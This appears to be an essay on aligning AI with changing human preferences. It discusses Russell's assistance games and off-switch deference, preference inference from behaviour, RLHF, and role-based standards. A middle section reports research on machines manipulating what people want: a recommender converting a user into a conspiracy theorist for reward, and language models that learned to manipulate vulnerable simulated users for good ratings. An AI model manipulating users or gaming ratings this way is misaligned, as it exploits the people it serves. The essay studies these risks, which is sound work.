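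People sometimes work to change their own preferences. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who try to acquire a value they only partly grasp. Someone who is bored by symphonies might take a class in classical music because she suspects there is something in them worth loving. She knows her reason is incomplete, and hopes to understand it better once she has changed.

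This helps with Russell's question of why anyone would seek a preference change. The student already cares a little about the music and about becoming someone who enjoys it, so she has a reason to seek the change even if she still mostly prefers silence. In the same way, Jonas might rate life B only 6 but sense that loyalty to one place has a value he can't yet feel. If he took the job for that reason, the editor's 9 would fulfil a hope he already had. But a cult recruit may also believe that she will understand everything later, so an aspiration doesn't guarantee that the change will be good.

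Russell suggests that machines learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about the processes that may change their preferences. He doubts that people can want their preferences to change in a specific direction without already having the preference they want. Someone who wishes she wanted less cake already prefers a future with less cake but lacks self-control. She might instead approve of a process, such as travelling widely, joining a lively intellectual community or spending time alone thinking about life. Russell calls such processes "preference-neutral" because the person doesn't expect them to push her preferences in any particular direction, and she hopes to be better off whatever the result.

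Russell recognises that neutrality can't be enough, since blows to the head may also have unpredictable effects. Neutrality doesn't seem necessary either, since Callard's student expects to move towards liking classical music and few people would object to that. It is also doubtful that travel is neutral, because many people recommend it in the hope that it will make the traveller more tolerant. Russell accepts that some will strongly disagree with his label.

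The two-movie test creates a further difficulty because it shows people in advance how their preferences will change. Before the screening, Jonas might regard ten years abroad as an experiment. Afterwards, he knows they will leave him tired of the news, so he can no longer view the process neutrally. He can still approve of its steps, such as making friends, seeing a war and growing older, but he now does so knowing where they lead.

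Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that values can change slowly or suddenly, and for external reasons, internal reasons or no particular reason. He adds that philosophers have discussed at length what this means for rational choice but have hardly considered what it means for autonomy. For Jonas, whether he was worn down by work he chose or by someone who wanted him to quit may matter more than how far his rating falls.

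### Machines that change what people want

Russell's machines would follow people's current preferences and adjust as these change, so they would not fix today's values for all time. But any useful machine will affect what people want, and it may have an incentive to do so, since some preferences are easier to satisfy than others.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, studied this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In the usual model, a machine takes a series of actions and tries to maximise the total reward assigned by one fixed function. Their model adds the person's state of mind, θ. The reward for an action can depend on θ, and the machine's actions can change θ.

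In one example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Ordinary Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. If doing nothing earns 0, a machine that shows them at every one of H steps collects

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

This is positive whenever H is greater than 2, so a machine that plans at least three steps ahead and scores each step by how Bob feels at the time will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have essentially this objective. A machine that scores only Bob's final opinion will convert him even if it plans just one step ahead.

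Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences stops the machine from turning him into a conspiracy theorist, but if he starts out as one, the machine will keep him one and pull him back whenever he begins to lose interest. The researchers call this "reward lock-in". They also adapt Parfit's poet example into a case where following initial preferences leads to misery. Derek longs to be a poet, so his machine encourages him to become one. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the machine keeps encouraging him because the old Derek would have approved. Something similar, though less severe, would happen to Jonas in Life A.

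Making the machine plan only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem either. The machine would no longer work toward converting Bob, but it might feed him clickbait, because it would ignore the later steps at which he feels cheated and stops trusting it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either allows influence that people might reasonably object to or makes the machine too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective lets a machine act only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, whatever state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, the machine can only do nothing. Jonas would probably get no help either. Suppose that without advice he would drift into life B. A machine that steered him towards A would need the approval of the editor he might have become, and the editor would probably object. On Bykvist's view,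 the editor's opinion of A is irrelevant because the editor would never have to live it.

The researchers also point out that the numbers alone may not determine the right answer. A child who hates her first piano lesson and later loves to play could have the same −100 and +100 as Bob, yet most people would want her teacher to persist. So someone has to judge which influences are acceptable, even if the machine knows exactly how each version of a person would rate everything.

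There is now experimental evidence of such influence. In work presented in 2025, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. In the same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study shows that language models can shift what people say they support without informing them better. It doesn't prove that they can change what someone fundamentally wants from life, because political opinions are partly beliefs.

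Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* that designers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets and take responsibility for how machines shape them over time. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and a person's sense of identity to abstract values. In Jonas's case, the correspondent and the editor want different things from an ordinary Tuesday, but both may still care about telling the truth in print. If the deeper layers survive in both lives, the older men have a better claim to speak for him, and even where their ratings conflict, they are judging from some of the same values.

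Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection. The last condition is the hardest to apply, because whatever changed a person's values may also have led them to endorse the change. Pettigrew discusses the same problem with nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people's choices without forbidding any. L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried about a test that accepts a nudge if the person approves of it afterwards. If the nudge leads to an experience that changes the person's values, they may approve only because their values changed. The videos that converted Bob would pass this test, since he would say afterwards that they had opened his eyes.

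Asking beforehand is safer, and the question should be about the process, as Russell suggests. Jonas could tell a machine today that he is willing to be changed by his work, his friends and honest arguments, but not by a news feed that someone has adjusted to make him content. The machine could follow that instruction without deciding whether A or B is the better life. But the older Jonas might like his feed and tell the machine to forget what he said at 26, which would put the machine in the same position as the Russian's wife.

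## Learning preferences over lives from behaviour

Nobody can show Jonas the movies, so a machine that advises him has to predict his choice from other evidence. In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes that the machine start out uncertain about what he prefers and treat everything he does as a clue. It can also learn from evidence about other people, since most books and films show people doing things and others getting upset about it. Russell adds that an alien who visited Earth while everyone was away on holiday could learn a lot about what people want by looking at their houses. For example, vases stand in the middle of tables because people don't want them to fall and break.

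A machine that learns from people's behaviour needn't copy it. Russell describes an official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's university education. A machine that watches him should learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, and then look for a way to help him without hurting anyone else.

### Assistance games

Russell arrived at this approach in 1997, when he and two colleagues were discussing how insects move. They wanted to train a simulated insect by rewarding it, but they didn't know what to reward. He realised that they needed to reverse the problem and work out the reward from the behaviour, which they already had. He called this inverse reinforcement learning. His colleague Pieter Abbeel later used it to teach model helicopters aerobatics. Abbeel's program inferred the path that expert pilots were aiming for and flew it better than they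 did. Copying the pilots' controls worked badly because flying conditions never repeat exactly.

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. But a surgeon with a student beside her will explain what she is doing and point out mistakes to avoid. Assistance games allow for this by including both the person and the machine. The machine's only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it doesn't know at the start. In one of Russell's examples, a robot called Robbie could book Harriet into an expensive hotel:

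1. *Prior.* Robbie thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to Harriet, with every value equally likely. The average is +10, so booking at once looks better than doing nothing, which is worth 0.
2. *Observed action.* Robbie can also explain his plan and wait. Harriet then either lets him go ahead or switches him off.
3. *Updated belief.* If she lets him go ahead, the booking must be worth more than 0 to her. Its average value is now +30.
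4. *Deference.* Robbie can work all this out in advance. There is a 60 percent chance that she will approve, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. This is more than 10, so he leaves the decision to her.

Robbie gains by waiting because Harriet's decision gives him information. If he were already certain what she would decide, he would have no reason to ask.

The example assumes that Harriet knows whether the hotel suits her. Suppose instead that she decides wrongly with probability q, whatever the booking is worth. Waiting is then worth

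0.6(1 − q) × 30 + 0.4q × (−20) = 18 − 26q,

which is more than 10 only if q is below about 31 percent. Russell likewise concludes that a robot should defer less to people who make more mistakes. A self-driving car shouldn't let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on the freeway. Harriet may be a good judge of hotels, but her error rate could be much higher if Robbie is proposing a career.

In an assistance game, Harriet can also use her actions to signal her preferences to Robbie. Suppose a paperclip is worth 45 cents to her and a staple 55 cents, but Robbie knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But Robbie would respond by making 90 staples, worth $49.50 to her, when 50 of each would be worth $50. So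 she makes one of each, giving up 10 cents to gain 50 cents. An observer who thought she was ignoring Robbie would wrongly conclude that she valued paperclips and staples equally.

Robbie can learn only preferences that he considered possible from the start. If he is sure that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to Harriet, but the true value is 12 cents, he will eventually become certain that it is 25. This is a serious problem for preferences over lives, which can depend on anything. A machine that assumed people care only about income, health and leisure would never learn that Nora minds whether Daniel is faithful. Russell's solution is to leave room for unknown concerns and look for a new one whenever the known ones can't explain what someone does. When he wrote the book, he knew of no working machine that did this.

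The basic game also assumes that the person knows her own preferences and acts on them rationally. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, researchers have extended it to people who do neither perfectly. But Russell writes that "we might as well go home" if people lack "roughly coherent and more-or-less stable preferences about the future".

### What working late shows

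A machine would need to know something about the limits of Lee Sedol's reasoning to infer from his losing moves at Go that he wanted to win. People also act within routines nested inside longer ones. Russell notes that while typing a sentence he considers how to finish it, but never whether to abandon it and take an online rap course. Some of the options he ignores might be better than what he is doing.

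Suppose Ines, an engineer with two small children, stays late at the office nine evenings out of ten. Each evening she decides whether to finish one more drawing. She never chooses between a life in which she ends up running the firm and one in which she eats dinner with her children, but her decisions gradually lead to one of them.

Many AI researchers would interpret her evenings with a model called Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person chooses option c is proportional to

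e^(βU(c)),

where U(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats mistakes as random.

Suppose a machine assumes that Ines does what she prefers 90 percent of the time, and that how she chooses to spend her evenings reflects the life she wants. If she stays late at work on nine of ten evenings, the evidence favours the life at the firm by 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to 1.

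But perhaps anyone in her position would stay late nine times out of ten, whichever life she preferred, because one more drawing always seems urgent. Her evenings would then be no evidence of which life she prefers. Suppose the machine starts by giving this explanation a 10 percent chance and treating her as equally likely to prefer either life. After ten evenings, it will put the chance that she prefers the life at home at about 9 percent. Ten thousand more evenings like these won't change that figure, because both explanations predict her behaviour equally well.

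### Separating preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents her preferences, and a planner p, which turns preferences into behaviour and includes all her biases and limitations. Her behaviour is then

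π = p(R).

They make the task as easy as possible by letting the machine know exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even so, any preferences at all are compatible with her behaviour. The proof is short: for any R, there is a planner that produces π whatever the preferences are. Ines's evenings, for example, fit all of these descriptions:

| The life Ines prefers | How she decides each evening | What she does |
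|---|---|---|
| Running the firm | Usually does what suits the life she prefers | Stays late nine times out of ten |
| Dinner with her children | Usually does the opposite of what suits the life she prefers | Stays late nine times out of ten |
| Dinner with her children | Gets caught up in one more drawing | Stays late nine times out of ten |
| Neither | Follows a habit | Stays late nine times out of ten |

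Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and show that it doesn't help here. Some of the simplest descriptions are useless. One is that Ines wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, and so never makes a mistake. A realistic description of her ambitions and biases would probably be longer. It would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an arbitrary number affects what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. (They argue for this last step informally and don't prove it.)

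Simplicity also can't rule out the opposite preferences. Let −p be the planner that treats any preferences as p would treat their opposites. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

"This person wants R and pursues it fairly well" is about as simple a hypothesis as "this person wants the opposite of R and pursues it terribly", because adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program.

Most people would dismiss the idea that Ines reliably works against herself. Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example where both explanations are believable. Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want his money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may want to attract him, believe from his confidence that he has the winning hand, and call so that he can enjoy a big win. In this hand, the two motives are exact opposites. Knowing whether she was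 thinking about her cards or his confidence would help to identify her motive. Watching her on other occasions would also help, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that anyone who interprets those occasions is already making many assumptions about her.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong, compares this to two physical theories that make all the same predictions. No evidence could favour one over the other, so a physicist can use either. But the difference matters for a machine that helps Ines, because it should offer her more projects if she prefers the firm and help her leave at five if she prefers home.

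Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible. People routinely judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree. The researchers infer that people share some assumptions, which they call normative assumptions, that aren't learned from observation alone. They think a few of these, together with enough data, might be enough. Russell suggests that one source of such assumptions is people's ability to use their own minds to simulate someone else's. A child, for example, can work out what her mother wants by considering what she herself would have to want in order to act the same way. He thinks machines lack this advantage.

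*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests assuming that people are "resource-rational", meaning that they make good use of limited time and mental effort. Continuing a drawing takes little thought, whereas reconsidering one's whole life takes a lot, so it makes sense that Ines usually continues. The assumption also makes it much less plausible that she reliably does the opposite of what she wants, since that would save her no effort. Decisions people make after longer thought also get more weight. If Ines spends a weekend every January planning her year and always resolves to work less, the machine should give this more weight than a few dozen late evenings.

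This seems a reasonable way to narrow the possibilities, but it depends on slower decisions coming closer to what people want. Ines may resolve to work less because she thinks a good mother would. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people differed on what was rational in Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

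Russell's definition is an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann ask for, because it defines what a person prefers by one hypothetical choice. If a machine could correctly predict what Ines would do in every situation, including at the screening, it could identify her preference in Russell's sense without having to separate it from her errors. But it would also have to treat any error she made at the screening, such as neglecting how long the good years lasted, as part of her preference. And a real machine has data only about her evenings, which are compatible with her choosing either movie.

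### Clips, answers and lives

AI developers ask people to compare things much smaller than lives. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots using a small version of the two-movie test. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and said which was better. They could also say that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. Russell's test doesn't allow that last answer. A program then learned to assign a reward to each moment so that the clip with the higher total was the one people were more likely to choose.

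Developers of language models now use pairs of answers instead of clips. Some train a separate model to predict people's ratings, while a newer method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the language model directly. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), both methods aim at "a static snapshot of preferences" from when developers collected the data. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reports that some researchers have replaced human raters with AI models. It examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute.

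Suppose Ines asks an AI assistant to help her finish a drawing at seven in the evening. A rater comparing two answers will sensibly choose the one that gets the drawing done sooner. If she asks for such help on 220 evenings a year for thirty years, she will get 6,600 good answers. She might still reject the resulting life if she saw a movie of it. None of the ratings would be wrong, because the raters were asked only which answer was better, not whether Ines should have gone home.

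A fragment also leaves out the events that give it meaning. Adding up rewards for separate moments works for a robot learning to move, but in a life the same quarrel can be part of a marriage that fails or one the couple saves. *Beyond Preferences* makes the same point about promises. A program can't tell from the present moment alone whether someone is keeping a promise, so the description of that moment has to include the relevant history. A rater who sees a single answer usually doesn't have that history.

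The ratings also don't show how important the rater's reasons are. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. Rejecting an answer because it is cruel counts the same as rejecting it because it is too long. A viewer choosing between two movies of their whole life can at least weigh a life's cruelty against its dullness.

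Small comparisons have the important advantage that people can actually make them. *Beyond Preferences* argues that even if people could compare whole lives, a list of their verdicts would be enormous and give little guidance about a life that wasn't on it. A machine would still need a shorter description of what matters to Ines.

### Standards for a role instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, *Philosophical Studies*, November 2024) argues that training comparisons do not measure anyone's preferences over lives. A rater who decides which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless is judging how good each one is as an answer from an assistant, a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement in the paper's terms. She may not want the answer for herself, just as a judge at a dog show may not want to take the winner home.

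Their broader criticism is that preferences are not basic. The statement that Ines prefers A to B ranks the two but leaves out her reasons, so it gives little indication of what she would think of C. They propose modelling her decision in three stages. She evaluates each option by several standards, such as whether it is interesting or good for her children. She then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts. On this model, a machine should learn her standards and how she weighs them, instead of treating her preferences as the starting point.

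Russell could accept much of this as advice about how to predict verdicts. Knowing why Ines liked one life would help a machine predict her verdict on another, and the two-movie test could still define what was being predicted. His main disagreement with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is about what the machine should aim for. They accept that learning a single score from people's preferences can be fine for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. But they think a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet the standards of its role, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on.

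If Ines asked such an assistant whether to try for a partnership in the firm, it would help her understand what each of the two lives would involve and leave the decision to her. It wouldn't assume it knew which life she prefers, and it would recognise that the choice may be hard because neither is better. It would pay attention to her deeper values as well as her immediate requests, and let those values develop without manipulating them. It would refuse to help her harm anyone else.

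The role-based approach has a clear advantage when a person has no settled preference. Under Russell's first principle, a machine should satisfy Ines's preferences, but the principle doesn't cover what to do if she has none between these two lives, or if the choice will change what she prefers. A good human adviser knows what to do in these cases, and the role-based approach tries to build on that knowledge.

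The two approaches are similar in other ways. Russell's machine is also uncertain about what people want and often leaves decisions to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mistakenly cite his book as considering only what people want for themselves, when he counts altruism among their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that an assistant would still have to learn what each user prefers. The standards of a good assistant don't specify how much Ines's dinners with her children matter to her.

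Russell would probably ask who gets to set the standards. He warns that trying to put the right values into machines is dangerous because it is so hard to get them exactly right. Negotiation may make standards fairer, but people can agree on a bad rule, and a machine that was certain of the rule would follow it as rigidly as any other fixed objective. Responding to Gardels, Russell argued that a machine can respect different ways of life by satisfying preferences. If its action affects only people with communitarian values, or only individualists, the result will reflect the values of those affected. When an action affects both groups, the decision-maker has to make a trade-off, whether it is a machine or the United Nations.

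Several papers from 2026 side with the critics of preferences. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that the standards of a role may sometimes override what people prefer. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", goes further. It argues that even coherent and legitimate preferences often lead societies towards dysfunction, so AI should instead meet a minimum standard that includes being accurate rather than flattering and honest rather than validating. But it justifies this standard by the kind of AI people would want on reflection, which is still an appeal to preferences, though not the ones people express when they rate answers. If Ines would rather hear that she is missing her children's childhood than have an assistant praise her dedication, Russell's machine should also tell her so.
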